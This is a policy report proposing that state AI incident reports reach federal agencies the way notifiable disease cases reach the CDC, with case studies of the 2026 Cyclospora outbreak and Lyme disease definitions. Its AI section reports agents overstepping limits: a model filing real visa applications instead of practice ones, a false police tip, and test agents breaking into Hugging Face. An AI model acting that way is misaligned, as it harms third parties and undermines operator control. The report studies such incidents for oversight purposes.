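# Notifiable disease surveillance as a model for routing state AI incident reports to federal responders

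## How disease cases and AI incidents are reported in the United States

Notifiable disease surveillance is the system through which health officials in the United States learn of individual cases of certain diseases and pool the records nationally. State law requires doctors and laboratories to report those cases to a health department, which then voluntarily sends records of many of them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. California, New York and Illinois have recently created something like the state part of this system for artificial intelligence (AI). Each has a law requiring the companies that train the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the state. No federal statute creates a general duty to report such incidents to the federal government, and there is no settled route for passing reports from a state office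 to the federal agencies that might be able to act on them.

### Reportable and notifiable

In public health, surveillance means the continuing collection of information about who is ill, with what and where, so that officials can act on it. Most of this information is collected locally. The CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?* reports that about 3,000 health departments gather data and pass it to 60 state, territorial and other departments, which send the CDC nearly 2.7 million cases a year. Doctors rarely deal with the CDC themselves. *Disease Control and the Physician–Patient Relationship* explains that, outside a few specific programmes, the agency does not take disease reports directly and works through the state departments.

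Disease surveillance in the United States distinguishes between reportable and nationally notifiable conditions. A reportable condition is one that state or local law requires doctors, laboratories or hospitals to report to a health department. Each state writes its own list. The department usually needs to know who the patient is because it may have to arrange treatment or trace the source of an outbreak. A nationally notifiable condition is one that states have voluntarily agreed to notify the CDC about, using a common definition. The CDC revises the list of about 120 nationally notifiable conditions every year with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the states' own body of disease specialists. For each case, the state sends the CDC a record called a case notification, which doesn't include the patient's name.

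A state's law may not require anyone to report a condition on the national list, in which case federal data leave out that state's cases. CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* gives the example of coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection of the lungs. Some states send the CDC no cases of it because they don't require it to be reported.

The Constitution gives the federal government no general power to protect health. Congress can act on health through its powers over commerce, spending and quarantine, but with few exceptions it has left the reporting of disease cases to state law. *Mandatory Reporting of Infectious Diseases by Clinicians* (Chorba, Berkelman and colleagues, 1989) reviewed the rules of every state and territory and found more than 160 infectious diseases and related conditions that at least one jurisdiction made reportable. The jurisdictions also differed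 over who had to report, how fast and to which office. The CDC has little power to make these rules uniform. It administers some federal health regulations, but the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* describes it as not primarily a regulatory agency.

Not every case is reported, even when the law requires it. Chorba and colleagues cite estimates that health departments hear of 6% to 90% of cases, depending on the disease. Doctors in New York City told researchers they did not report cases because they did not know which diseases were on the list or how to report them, worried about confidentiality, or thought the list was too long. Doctors in Vermont often assumed that the laboratory had already reported the case. Case counts are still useful for following trends as long as the share of cases that goes unreported stays roughly constant.

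In return for reporting cases, a state health authority can call in CDC investigators when it can't handle an outbreak alone. Between fiscal years 1985 and 1988, the CDC received 307 domestic requests for this help, and 134 of them concerned diseases that were reportable in the jurisdiction that made the request.

### How the national system came about

Federal collection of disease reports began in 1878, when Congress authorised the Marine Hospital Service, the forerunner of the Public Health Service, to gather reports of cholera, smallpox, plague and yellow fever from American consuls overseas for use in quarantine. According to CDC's *Case Surveillance History*, Congress did not extend the weekly collection to state and city authorities until 1893. Massachusetts had asked doctors to send voluntary weekly postcards in 1874, and Michigan had made reporting compulsory in 1883. By 1901 every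 state required reporting of selected diseases, but states decided separately whether to take part in national reporting, and that took longer. Chorba and colleagues date the participation of all states to 1925, after the 1916 polio epidemic and the 1918 influenza had increased interest. The CDC's timeline gives 1928, by which point the District of Columbia, Hawaii and Puerto Rico were also reporting.

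The states still had no common list. In 1950 Alexander Langmuir, who ran epidemiology at the CDC, asked the association of state health officials to convene the state epidemiologists to decide which diseases to report nationally. They met in 1951 and settled on 41, the first list that all states had agreed to, according to CDC's *Notifiable Disease Surveillance and Notifiable Disease Statistics* (1996). By then every state had had a reporting law for half a century. The conference became a formal organisation, now the CSTE, in 1955, and in 1961 the CDC took over collecting and publishing the figures.

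### What counts as an AI incident

The state AI laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more computing power than a threshold set in the law. What those companies should report is much less settled than it is for measles. Matias and Zhang (2026) say in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for AI incidents. Recent events give some idea of the range of incidents that could be reported.

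Several AI incidents have involved agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps by using websites, files and programs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model whose developer, Anthropic, had told it to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. In a more serious incident, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. People can also deliberately use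 AI as a weapon. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

Federal guidance from October 2026 defines a "super intelligence control incident", or control incident, as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance uses "super intelligence" because of an executive order that, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), tells the executive branch to write that term in place of "artificial intelligence". An event can be a control incident even if it harms no one outside the company. The AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an outsider tricked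 the agent into misbehaving, the event does not count as a control incident. A near miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Hoefer points out that the visa applications look like a control incident under these federal definitions. They would not automatically be a critical safety incident, which California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold.

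SB 53 was the first state law of its kind, and it came when Washington had "largely declined to act" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York and Illinois have since followed, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the elements common to the three laws. The October federal guidance is voluntary. A White House task force has told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

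These are the main bodies on the two sides:

- CDC: receives case notifications from the states, publishes national figures and helps states investigate outbreaks.
- CSTE: the states' body that votes on what is nationally notifiable and how to define it.
- Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services: receives incident reports under SB 53.
- DIGIT: the New York office that monitors incidents and enforces that state's law, the RAISE Act.
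- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology: a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies.
- CAISSI: the Commerce Department's centre for testing and standards for advanced AI, earlier called CAISI.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: takes reports of cyber incidents and software vulnerabilities and helps defend civilian networks.
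- NSA, the National Security Agency: an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, and co-author of the October guidance with NIST and CISA.
- Super Intelligence Force: the White House task force.

### Who in Washington should get the report?

A health department that learns of a tuberculosis case can see that the patient gets treatment, test the people around them and look for a common source. An emergency office can do less when it learns that an AI agent has escaped its test and entered other companies' computers. Those computers may be in another state or country, and the people who understand the model mostly work for the company that made the report. A state can sue afterwards, as California's attorney general did on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But the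 attack had happened that summer, and a lawsuit filed months later cannot help a company while an agent is still in its systems.

A state that receives a serious report may need to pass it to a federal body, which could be a recipient, a responder or both. A federal recipient is the body to which the report is addressed. A federal responder is a body that can act on it by investigating, warning others, assisting or ordering something stopped. For disease, the CDC is both, at least as far as investigating, warning and assisting go. For AI, the two roles could easily belong to different bodies. NIST, for example, could receive every report in the country and still have no power to order anything stopped.

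### Where the existing proposals look for a model

Most people who have considered AI incident reporting have looked to industries where reports go straight to a federal body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the approach that SB 53 follows, points to the systems for aircraft incidents, vehicle defects, vaccine side effects and cyber incidents. The vaccine system comes closest to public health practice, but it is also federal, run jointly by the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1989, according to Chorba and colleagues, reports about publicly purchased vaccines still went through the local or state health department to the CDC, while reports about privately purchased vaccines usually went directly to the FDA.

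Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, asked Congress to create a voluntary national hub for AI incidents at a cost of $10–25 million a year. They modelled it on a public list of software vulnerabilities that CISA funds, the confidential system through which aviation workers report safety problems, and reporting at the FDA. They favoured placing the hub at NIST because companies might be franker with an agency that has no enforcement role. Robusto made nearly the same case in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Since he also co-wrote the earlier memo, the two papers are largely one proposal and not independent support for the idea. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and would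 require AI providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, perhaps over a permanently staffed telephone line like the one for nuclear incidents. The agency would then coordinate containment.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare AI incidents with disease in detail. They use statistical methods from epidemiology, such as correcting for late reports and dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use, and they sort types of AI harm into six phases that run from no evidenced occurrence to rare and mitigated. They apply the comparison to interpreting reports that someone has already received, and do not cover how reports get from state to federal government.

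Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI incident reporting modelled on the way states notify the CDC. This is partly because the 2024 memo came before any of the three state laws, when there were no state reports to pass on and direct reporting to the federal government was the obvious thing to propose. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from September 2026, does examine the state laws, but its seven recommendations cover what developers should report and what should happen next, not how a state should share a report with federal agencies.

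CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued against relying on state initiatives for AI incident reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which looks at reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, warns that they would probably produce uneven data that nobody could combine. CSET prefers a framework of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with minimum requirements set by a single authority. This is close to the reverse of a system in which states choose their own lists and volunteer the results.

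Disease reporting supports this warning. For years, some states counted anyone whose laboratory culture grew *Salmonella*, while others counted only people with symptoms, so their totals were not comparable. The CDC and the CSTE fixed this without a federal mandate by writing standard case definitions, the criteria that decide whether an event counts as a case, which the CSTE approved in May 1989. By then, every state had required doctors to report diseases for nearly ninety years, and AI developers are unlikely to give regulators that long to standardize incident definitions.

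## From laboratory to CDC: the path of one foodborne infection

In the summer of 2026, nearly 13,000 people in the United States fell ill with cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection caused by the microscopic parasite Cyclospora. Federal investigators traced the outbreak to lettuce from one company in Mexico. Perrone (2026), in *Cyclospora found at Mexican farm linked to lettuce outbreak, FDA says*, called it the largest foodborne Cyclospora outbreak in US history. The infection causes watery diarrhoea that can last for a month or longer. It rarely passes directly from one person to another, so a sudden rise in cases usually means that many people have eaten the same contaminated food.

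Michigan normally records 40 to 50 cases of cyclosporiasis a year. *Cyclosporiasis Outbreak in Michigan, May–July 2026* (Hasan, Leahy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state recorded 14,492 between 22 June and 26 August 2026. The record of each infection could go from a laboratory to a county nurse, then to the state and finally to the CDC.

### A positive test and the duty to report it

Nobody can report a case until somebody has tested for it, so a patient with cyclosporiasis could go unreported if the doctor ordered only the standard stool examination for parasites. On 14 July the CDC warned doctors, laboratories and health departments in an advisory, *Domestically Acquired Cyclosporiasis Cases in Multiple U.S. States, 2026* (2026), that this examination might miss Cyclospora. Doctors had to ask for a specific test. In Michigan, St. Clair County Health Department (2026) had already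 told local doctors this on 2 July. It recommended a genetic test that checks for several gut infections at once and offered testing at the state laboratory.

Once a laboratory finds the parasite, it must report it under a 1978 Michigan statute, which requires doctors, other health care providers and laboratories to report the diseases on the state's list. *Reportable Diseases in Michigan* (2026), a guide from the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services (MDHHS), sets a deadline of 24 hours from diagnosis, with some exceptions. Federal health privacy law expressly allows these reports. The State of Michigan warns laboratories that it will refer suspected violations of the reporting rules to the licensing boards of the professionals responsible.

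The doctor and the laboratory must each report the case, so a health department can learn of a patient from the laboratory even if the doctor forgets. But each may also leave the job to the other, as the doctors in Vermont showed. The report goes to the local health department or straight into the Michigan Disease Surveillance System, a statewide database. MDHHS's *Notification Requirements for Communicable Disease Reporting* (2024) requires local departments to phone the state immediately about diseases such as smallpox and plague, and to report ordinary diseases within 24 hours.

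### The county's interviews and the state's analysis

A positive test shows that someone has the parasite but not which food carried it, so the local health department has to interview the patient to find out. CDC explains in an older account of local follow-up that, for some other diseases, the same staff might also close premises where people were still catching the infection.

Michigan Public's *Nurses chase Cyclospora using grocery receipts, food apps and detailed interviews* (2026) describes this work in Washtenaw County, where more than 900 people had fallen ill. Linda Kim, a nurse who normally works in the county's immunisation clinic, had spoken to more than 100 of them. Symptoms can take two weeks to appear, and most people can't remember what they ate that long ago, so she asked patients to check their restaurant receipts and grocery app purchases. She also asked for details such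 as whether their taco had been crunchy or soft. The nurses tried to keep each call under an hour.

Michigan did not have enough people to make all the calls quickly. Federal grant cuts had ended a contract that paid for 123 full-time staff across 44 of the state's 45 local health departments. The state won back some of the money in court, but Washtenaw County still had to scale back part of its surveillance work. By 22 July, investigators had interviewed 3,114 (51.3%) of the 6,065 patients reported in Michigan.

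Hasan and colleagues report that 69.6% of the patients interviewed had eaten food from one restaurant chain, compared with 2.2% of Michigan patients in 2022–2025 who had caught the infection without travelling abroad. Investigators then identified the ingredients in the meals of an early group of 190 people who had eaten at the chain. Iceberg lettuce was in the meals of 170 of them, tomatoes in 109 and onions in 34. Among patients who did not recall eating at the chain, just over half of those who could answer had eaten iceberg lettuce somewhere else.

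This was strong evidence but not proof. The Michigan team had no comparison group of healthy people, no contaminated lettuce and no information about where restaurants had bought their produce. Also, 156 patients did not remember eating lettuce or anything from the chain. They might have forgotten or caught the parasite from another food.

The state warned people anyway, without needing federal permission, and its warnings became more specific as the interviews came in. On 1 July, MDHHS's *Outbreak of cyclosporiasis occurring in Michigan* (2026) reported more than 170 cases with no known cause. Three days later, MDHHS (2026) reported 572 cases and advised people on handling fresh produce, after which several restaurants voluntarily took ingredients off their menus. On 13 July, MDHHS (2026) said that lettuce had come up repeatedly in the investigation, although the state had not yet identified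 a definite source.

### Telling the CDC

Michigan told the CDC about the rise in cases on 25 June, though no law required the state to do so. Michigan Public (2026) dates the state's first case to 22 June, so the CDC knew within three days, before the public did and long before anyone suspected lettuce.

The case notifications that follow omit patients' names but can include each patient's age and other characteristics, test results and possible exposures, which the state has already collected for its own purposes. According to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2025), most of the burden on states is the initial programming needed to add a disease or a new question to their systems. After that, CDC estimates that each response takes an average of 20 minutes.

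How soon a state should notify the CDC depends on the disease. CDC (2026) sets out three speeds in a protocol that the CSTE approved in June 2025:

| Deadline | What the health department does | Example | Cases it should notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Phones the CDC's emergency operations centre, then sends an electronic record by the next business day | Foodborne botulism | All cases, before anyone has classified them |
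| 24 hours | Phones the same centre, then sends a record in the next scheduled transmission | Measles | Confirmed cases |
| Routine | Sends a record in the next electronic reporting cycle | Cyclosporiasis | Confirmed and probable cases |

The two telephone deadlines run from the moment a case meets the criteria for notification, which may be well after the patient fell ill. They come from position statements that the states' own epidemiologists vote on, as they do on case definitions, and are not legally binding. The deadline can depend on the circumstances of a case as well as the disease. A state should phone within four hours if it suspects that someone has released plague deliberately, but any other plague case is routine. By 1912 the states already had different speeds for different diseases, with a list of five to report to the Surgeon General immediately by telegraph and ten to report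 by monthly letter.

A state office that learnt an AI agent was still active inside another company's network would want something like the four-hour call. It would also want the botulism rule, under which the state phones before it has worked out exactly what kind of case it has.

Cyclosporiasis is on the slowest of the three schedules, and the records take much longer than one reporting cycle to arrive. CDC's *Surveillance of Cyclosporiasis* (2026) estimates that six weeks pass between the start of a patient's illness and the report to the CDC. If Michigan had relied on routine records alone, the CDC might not have seen the June cases until late July or August. The CDC learned of them sooner because health departments also contact it directly when they suspect an outbreak.

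### What Michigan got back

Michigan's database covered only Michigan, so it could not show whether people in Ohio or Kentucky were falling ill from the same food. The CDC could combine the states' cases. On 14 July it linked more than 400 cases in four states (CDC, *Investigation Update*, 2026). Three days later it had linked 1,644 cases in five states, all in people who had reported eating at Taco Bell. The CDC relied on Michigan's analysis of the 190 meals for evidence about ingredients. When the agency declared the outbreak over on 11 September, it had linked 12,883 cases in 21 states.

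The CDC also offered laboratory help. Laboratories can compare whole Salmonella genomes to see whether patients caught the same strain. That method isn't available for Cyclospora, so the CDC compares selected genetic markers in stool samples. In August it reported that the parasites from patients in this outbreak were genetically related, which supported the idea of a common source. The recall had happened a month before, so the genetic work confirmed an earlier finding.

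The help included staff. Two of the people who wrote Michigan's report held positions at both the state health department and the CDC. One was Hasan, who belonged to the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the CDC's training programme for outbreak investigators. States can't always count on this support. The CDC had also stationed an employee at the Washtenaw County health department, but the federal government fired, rehired and then furloughed that person during the funding cuts.

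The FDA, which regulates most food, was responsible for tracing the lettuce. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) explains that the FDA worked backwards from the Taco Bell restaurants where patients had eaten to the restaurants' one shared supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico. The agency increased border checks and worked with both companies. On 17 July, Taylor Farms recalled all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico, and Taco Bell stopped using it. The recalled lettuce had gone to restaurants and other food businesses in at least 31 states.

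Infections peaked at more than 1,000 in a single day before the recall and averaged fewer than two a day in August. The recall probably caused much of the decline, although some restaurants had already dropped ingredients after Michigan's warning of 4 July.

On 18 July the FDA reported a positive test on a lettuce sample from the border, but a day later it withdrew the result as a false positive. Its inspectors eventually found the parasite at the Mexican farm, in a wastewater tank and a drainage ditch. But when the agency closed its investigation on 2 October, Perrone reports, it still did not know how the parasite had got into the lettuce. Patients' memories and the restaurants' shared supplier had been enough evidence for the recall.

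The recall came 22 days after Michigan first contacted the CDC. Christina Zilke, a nursing supervisor in Washtenaw County, thought this was too slow and complained that restaurants were removing lettuce before the CDC had named it. Gwen Biggerstaff, a CDC official, had said on 14 July that finding the source of a cyclosporiasis outbreak often takes a long time, partly because symptoms appear so late. The delay between eating and falling ill accounts for some of the 22 days, but the federal agencies also did not publicly name lettuce until 16 July, three days after Michigan named it on 13 July.

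### How many cases get through, and how late

The 2026 outbreak got much attention, so it may show the system at its best. Older studies give a better idea of ordinary reporting. *Completeness of Notifiable Infectious Disease Reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies published between 1970 and 1999 that estimated the share of cases reported to health departments. The estimates ranged from 9% to 99%, and the disease made the most difference. On average, 79% of cases of AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis were reported, compared with 49% for all other diseases. Studies of this kind usually check reports against hospital or laboratory records, so they tend to miss people who never saw a doctor.

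In *Statewide System of Electronic Notifiable Disease Reporting From Clinical Laboratories*, Effler and colleagues (1999) compared automated and conventional reporting to the health department from three commercial laboratories in Hawaii while both methods were in use. The automated system produced 2.3 times as many reports, and they arrived an average of 3.8 days earlier. The researchers estimated that the automated system caught 80% of cases and conventional reporting caught 38%.

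*A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting and Spontaneous Reporting of Notifiable Conditions* (Overhage, Grannis and McDonald, 2008) found a bigger difference in Indiana. Automated reporting there identified 4.4 times as many cases as the reports people sent in themselves, and did so 7.9 days sooner.

Neither comparison covers the next step, from the state to the CDC. In *Evaluation of Reporting Timeliness of Public Health Surveillance Systems for Infectious Diseases*, Jajosky and Groseclose (2004) found that the median delay in the national system ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease, which can kill within a day or two, to 40 days for whooping cough. The CDC's 2026 estimate of six weeks for cyclosporiasis is slightly longer than the longest of these. The figures concern different diseases and are not strictly comparable, but they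 give no sign that two decades of better computers have made routine notification fast.

National counts from 2026 show that many cases got stuck awaiting further analysis. On 14 July the CDC had 1,645 confirmed cases acquired in the United States and more than 5,100 others that needed further analysis. By 10 August it had 13,895 confirmed cases and at least 10,455 unresolved ones. *CDC reporting almost 20,000 confirmed patients in Cyclospora outbreak* (Beach, 2026) gives 6,149 unresolved cases for early September. The unresolved share of all known cases therefore fell from about three quarters in mid-July to 43% in August and just under a quarter in September. These national totals include cyclosporiasis cases unrelated to the lettuce.

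The FDA gave two main reasons why states reported higher numbers than the federal agencies. States may count probable as well as confirmed cases, and they may count early reports that have not yet reached the CDC. Probable cases explain almost none of the difference in Michigan, where they made up only 62 of the 6,065 cases on 22 July. By that date, Michigan investigators had interviewed 2,168 patients who had eaten at the restaurant chain. Two days later, the CDC had counted only 1,947 such patients across nine states. The CDC left out illnesses that began before 22 June, which accounts for some of the difference, but much of the rest must come from reports that had not yet reached the CDC.

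Interviews probably caused part of the backlog. Before the CDC counts a case as domestic, someone has to establish that the patient did not travel abroad in the two weeks before falling ill. A laboratory can send its result automatically, but the result doesn't include the patient's travel history. The check matters because by 10 August the agency had also confirmed 1,530 cases in people who had been abroad.

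The CDC had also given up one way of checking its numbers. A year earlier, it had dropped Cyclospora from FoodNet, a programme in which health officials in selected areas actively seek reports of infections from laboratories (Henderson, 2026, *Cyclospora Cases Climb, But Actual Number Unclear*).

### Why a legal duty was not enough

The Hawaii and Indiana results are the best evidence that the law did not hold reporting back. Automated reporting found two to four times as many cases as conventional reporting in the same places, under the same legal duties. With automation, nobody had to remember to report or know which diseases were on the list. A stricter law might have made more doctors remember, but it would have done nothing for patients with no diagnosis, because the duty to report begins only when someone identifies the disease.

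Automated reporting depends on laboratories, which produce results in a standard form and have little reason to hide them. AI incidents have no obvious equivalent. The developer usually has the best evidence of what its model did, but it may have to judge for itself whether the event meets the legal definition, and a report may expose it to a lawsuit. Because there are far fewer developers than doctors, a state can easily make sure they all know the rules, but it will have more trouble learning of an incident that a developer missed or decided not to report.

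Health departments also need staff to follow up on reports, and a reporting law cannot supply that staff. Michigan received thousands of reports in a month, but it had to interview patients to learn what they had eaten, and about half had not been interviewed by 22 July.

Although states send cases to the CDC voluntarily, 47 had sent cases of cyclosporiasis by 10 August. Pennsylvania took part even though reporting the disease is voluntary there, and by 24 July the CDC had linked some of the state's cases to the outbreak. States had a practical reason to cooperate because the lettuce came from abroad and no state health department could have traced it to 31 states by itself.

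## How states agree on what counts as a case: Lyme disease in 2022

The CDC could add Michigan's cyclosporiasis cases to those of other states because the states had already agreed on what a case of cyclosporiasis was. They make these agreements through the CSTE, in documents called position statements, which set out a case definition and can also recommend that a condition become nationally notifiable. *Overview*, a CSTE presentation (Richardson, Lichtenstein Cone and Ramadugu, 2023), counts 59 member jurisdictions and more than 740 position statements since the 1980s.

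In 2021 the members approved a new definition of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks. It took effect in January 2022, and the national case count for that year was 69% higher than the 2017–2019 average, mostly because of the new definition.

### From a draft to the national list

An epidemiologist at a state, local, tribal or territorial health department must sponsor each position statement, and CDC staff often help write it. Statements are usually due 13 weeks before the annual business meeting, according to CSTE's *Position Statements*. Specialists then review the draft, a committee decides whether to advance it, and members comment on it. The author presents it at CSTE's annual conference, which attracts more than 2,800 epidemiologists according to Virginia Department of Health's *CSTE Conference 2026* (2026). Members can suggest wording changes at the conference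 before the responsible committee votes.

State and territorial representatives, who have one vote each, make the final decision at the business meeting. CSTE's *2020 Interim Position Statement Process* explains that they can pass all the uncontroversial statements in a single vote.

Members vote separately on whether to make the condition nationally notifiable. According to CDC, this designation means the members think every state should require reporting by law. They can therefore agree on a definition without agreeing that every state should collect the cases. In 2021, they wrote a definition for alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat, but left each state to decide whether to track it.

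A state can still decline, as Hawaii has with Lyme disease. When the CDC puts the year's votes into effect, it writes to the state epidemiologists to explain how to claim an exception. McIntyre (2026), in *2026 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*, offered one to any state whose law did not require reporting of children's deaths from COVID-19.

The CDC also needs permission from the White House budget office before it can accept notifications of a new condition. The CSTE approved the statement on children's COVID-19 deaths in 2025, but in March 2026 the CDC was still waiting for permission to receive the records.

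### What a position statement contains

Each statement has separate criteria for which events people should report to a health department and which of those count as cases. The reporting criteria can be much broader. Under the 2025 statement on campylobacteriosis, a common gut infection, a laboratory result can trigger a report even if the patient has no symptoms. An illness should also trigger a report, even without a test, if the patient has a known link to a confirmed or probable case.

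The health department then classifies the event as a confirmed, probable or suspected case, or as not a case. It may use symptoms and other clinical evidence, laboratory results, and evidence of exposure such as contact with a known case. The statement also includes criteria for telling a new case from an old one. A person can count as a new case of Lyme disease only once in a calendar year, while the interval for campylobacteriosis is now 90 days. The statement also recommends how urgently states should notify the CDC, and a technical supplement gives the criteria as logic that a computer can apply.

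An expanding red rash is the typical early sign of Lyme disease, but it counts for surveillance only if a health care provider has seen it and it measures at least 5 centimetres across. CDC warns doctors not to use the surveillance definition for diagnosis, and a doctor can properly treat someone for Lyme disease even if the state never counts the case.

### Why the states rewrote the Lyme definition

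Laboratories usually test for Lyme disease by looking for antibodies in the blood. Before 2022, a positive test was generally not enough to count someone as a case. Health department staff also had to find out from the doctor whether the patient had been ill with Lyme disease, and in the worst-affected states they had thousands of positive tests to follow up every year.

In *Potential quantitative effect of a laboratory-based approach to Lyme disease surveillance*, Kugeler, Cervantes and colleagues (2022) examined what happened to those tests in ten of these states between 2012 and 2018. On average, 55% of people with laboratory evidence of infection became confirmed or probable cases, and another 18% were found not to be cases. About 23% stayed in the suspected class because nobody had obtained their clinical information. The states did not send suspected cases to the CDC.

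The work also achieved little in places where Lyme disease was already common. Officials there were mostly teaching people how to avoid ticks, and another case did not usually change what they did. In a state where the disease was rare, one case might be the first sign that it was spreading there, so a careful investigation was worthwhile.

New York and Massachusetts, which had some of the heaviest Lyme disease caseloads, replaced the standard method with their own, and many of their cases never reached the CDC as a result. By then, states shared a national definition but applied it quite differently. A 2017 revision had changed the rules only for states with little Lyme disease, so the workload in states with many cases stayed the same.

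The 2022 definition gave the two groups of states different rules:

| Class | High-incidence states | Low-incidence states |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Not used | Clinical evidence and strong laboratory evidence |
| Probable | Strong laboratory evidence alone | Clinical evidence and weaker laboratory evidence |
| Suspected | Weaker laboratory evidence alone | Laboratory evidence with no clinical information, or the rash with no laboratory evidence |

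A state moves permanently into the high-incidence group once it has averaged at least 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people for three consecutive years. Under the table's rules, New York, a high-incidence state, no longer has any confirmed cases of Lyme disease, because every case it sends to the CDC is classed as probable, however good the test. Anyone who compared only confirmed cases would conclude that the disease had vanished from the places where it is most common.

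### Why the count rose

*Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, 2024) compares the first year's figures with those from before the COVID-19 pandemic. The table combines the paper's state figures to separate New York and Massachusetts from the rest.

| | Average per year, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
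| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | +3,408% |
| Other 14 high-incidence jurisdictions | 30,068 | 37,884 | +26% |
| Low-incidence jurisdictions | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +69% |

New York and Massachusetts, the two states that the researchers named as having used their own methods, produced about two thirds of the national increase. It is very unlikely that Massachusetts really had 35 times as much Lyme disease as a few years earlier, especially since the count in neighbouring New Hampshire fell by 28%.

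In their 2022 study, Kugeler, Cervantes and colleagues had also estimated from old records that the change to counting by laboratory evidence would raise the numbers in high-incidence states by an average of 20%. They left out the states that had departed furthest from the standard method, so they warned that the national effect was unknown. The 26% rise outside New York and Massachusetts is close to their estimate, although the two figures use different baseline years and the estimate gave small states the same weight as large ones.

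Even better evidence comes from Nova Scotia, a Canadian province that switched in 2023 to a case definition based on laboratory evidence alone. *Changing case definition* (Nsitem, Cram and colleagues, 2026) applied both the old and new definitions to data from 2018 to 2022. The old definition gave 1,745 confirmed cases and the new one gave 4,238. A change in the disease cannot explain the difference because both counts cover the same people over the same period.

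The gap between the old and new counts in Nova Scotia was narrowest in 2019 and widest in 2022, after the pandemic had taken staff away from following up Lyme tests. The old count depended partly on how much time public health nurses had. It showed no clear trend over the five years, while the new count rose steadily, even after the researchers allowed for a more sensitive test introduced in 2021. In Nova Scotia, at least, the old definition seems to have hidden a real increase.

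The new definition probably doesn't explain all of the American rise either. More sensitive tests had come into use in the United States since 2019. In low-incidence states, the new rules for probable cases were stricter, and the median rate of disease fell by 24%. But under those same rules Michigan's count rose by 73% and Ohio's by 61%, which the definition can't easily explain.

The count rose again in 2023, to more than 89,000 cases, according to an earlier version of CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data*. That was over 40% more than in 2022, with no change in the case definition. Some of the increase may have come from better record-keeping. In 2022, health departments had trouble recognising results from the newer tests in their computer systems, and the tests got their own standard codes only in early 2023. Ticks may also have infected more people in 2023, and the case counts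 alone cannot separate the two effects.

### What the new count leaves out

The new definition made data from high-incidence states more comparable with each other, but Kugeler, Earley and colleagues say that it rules out detailed comparison with earlier data. The change also affected the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes Lyme disease figures as an indicator of climate change. EPA's *Technical Documentation* (2024) notes that the agency had to revise every figure to fit the 2022 definition and other changes in method.

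Nova Scotia could compare case counts from before and after the definition changed because it still had the original laboratory results and could reclassify them. If a state office kept only its final decision on each AI incident, and not the facts behind it, it couldn't make that comparison. After a change in definition, it couldn't tell whether AI agents were escaping their tests more often or developers were reporting under a broader rule.

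States recorded when the patient fell ill for 68% of cases in 2017–2019, but for only 5% in 2022. High-incidence states also stopped counting people who had the rash but no positive test. These people are often in the early stages of the disease, because antibodies take time to appear. In five of the states in the 2022 study, an average of 18% of confirmed cases had come from doctors' reports with no accompanying laboratory report.

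*Changes to CDC's Lyme case definition may result in more undercounting*, by Newby, raised the concern on a patient advocacy website that the new definition could miss more cases. The national total rose, but it still missed most patients. CDC cites an estimate from insurance claims that about 476,000 people a year are treated for Lyme disease, and the 2022 count was 13% of that. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the insurance figure probably includes people who did not have the disease.

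Cases can also be overcounted, because antibodies can remain in the blood for years after treatment and a positive test may reflect an old infection. The rate of reported disease more than doubled among people aged 65 and over but rose by only 12% among children aged 5 to 9. Old infections and more frequent testing of older people could each explain part of this difference. In *Spike in Lyme Disease Cases Reflects More Accurate Surveillance*, the CDC told Scientific American that old infections were probably a small fraction of the total. The fraction may be larger than that suggests, because when the ten states in the 2022 study did obtain clinical information, they rejected about a quarter of the people with positive tests, although some of those were repeat reports and false positives.

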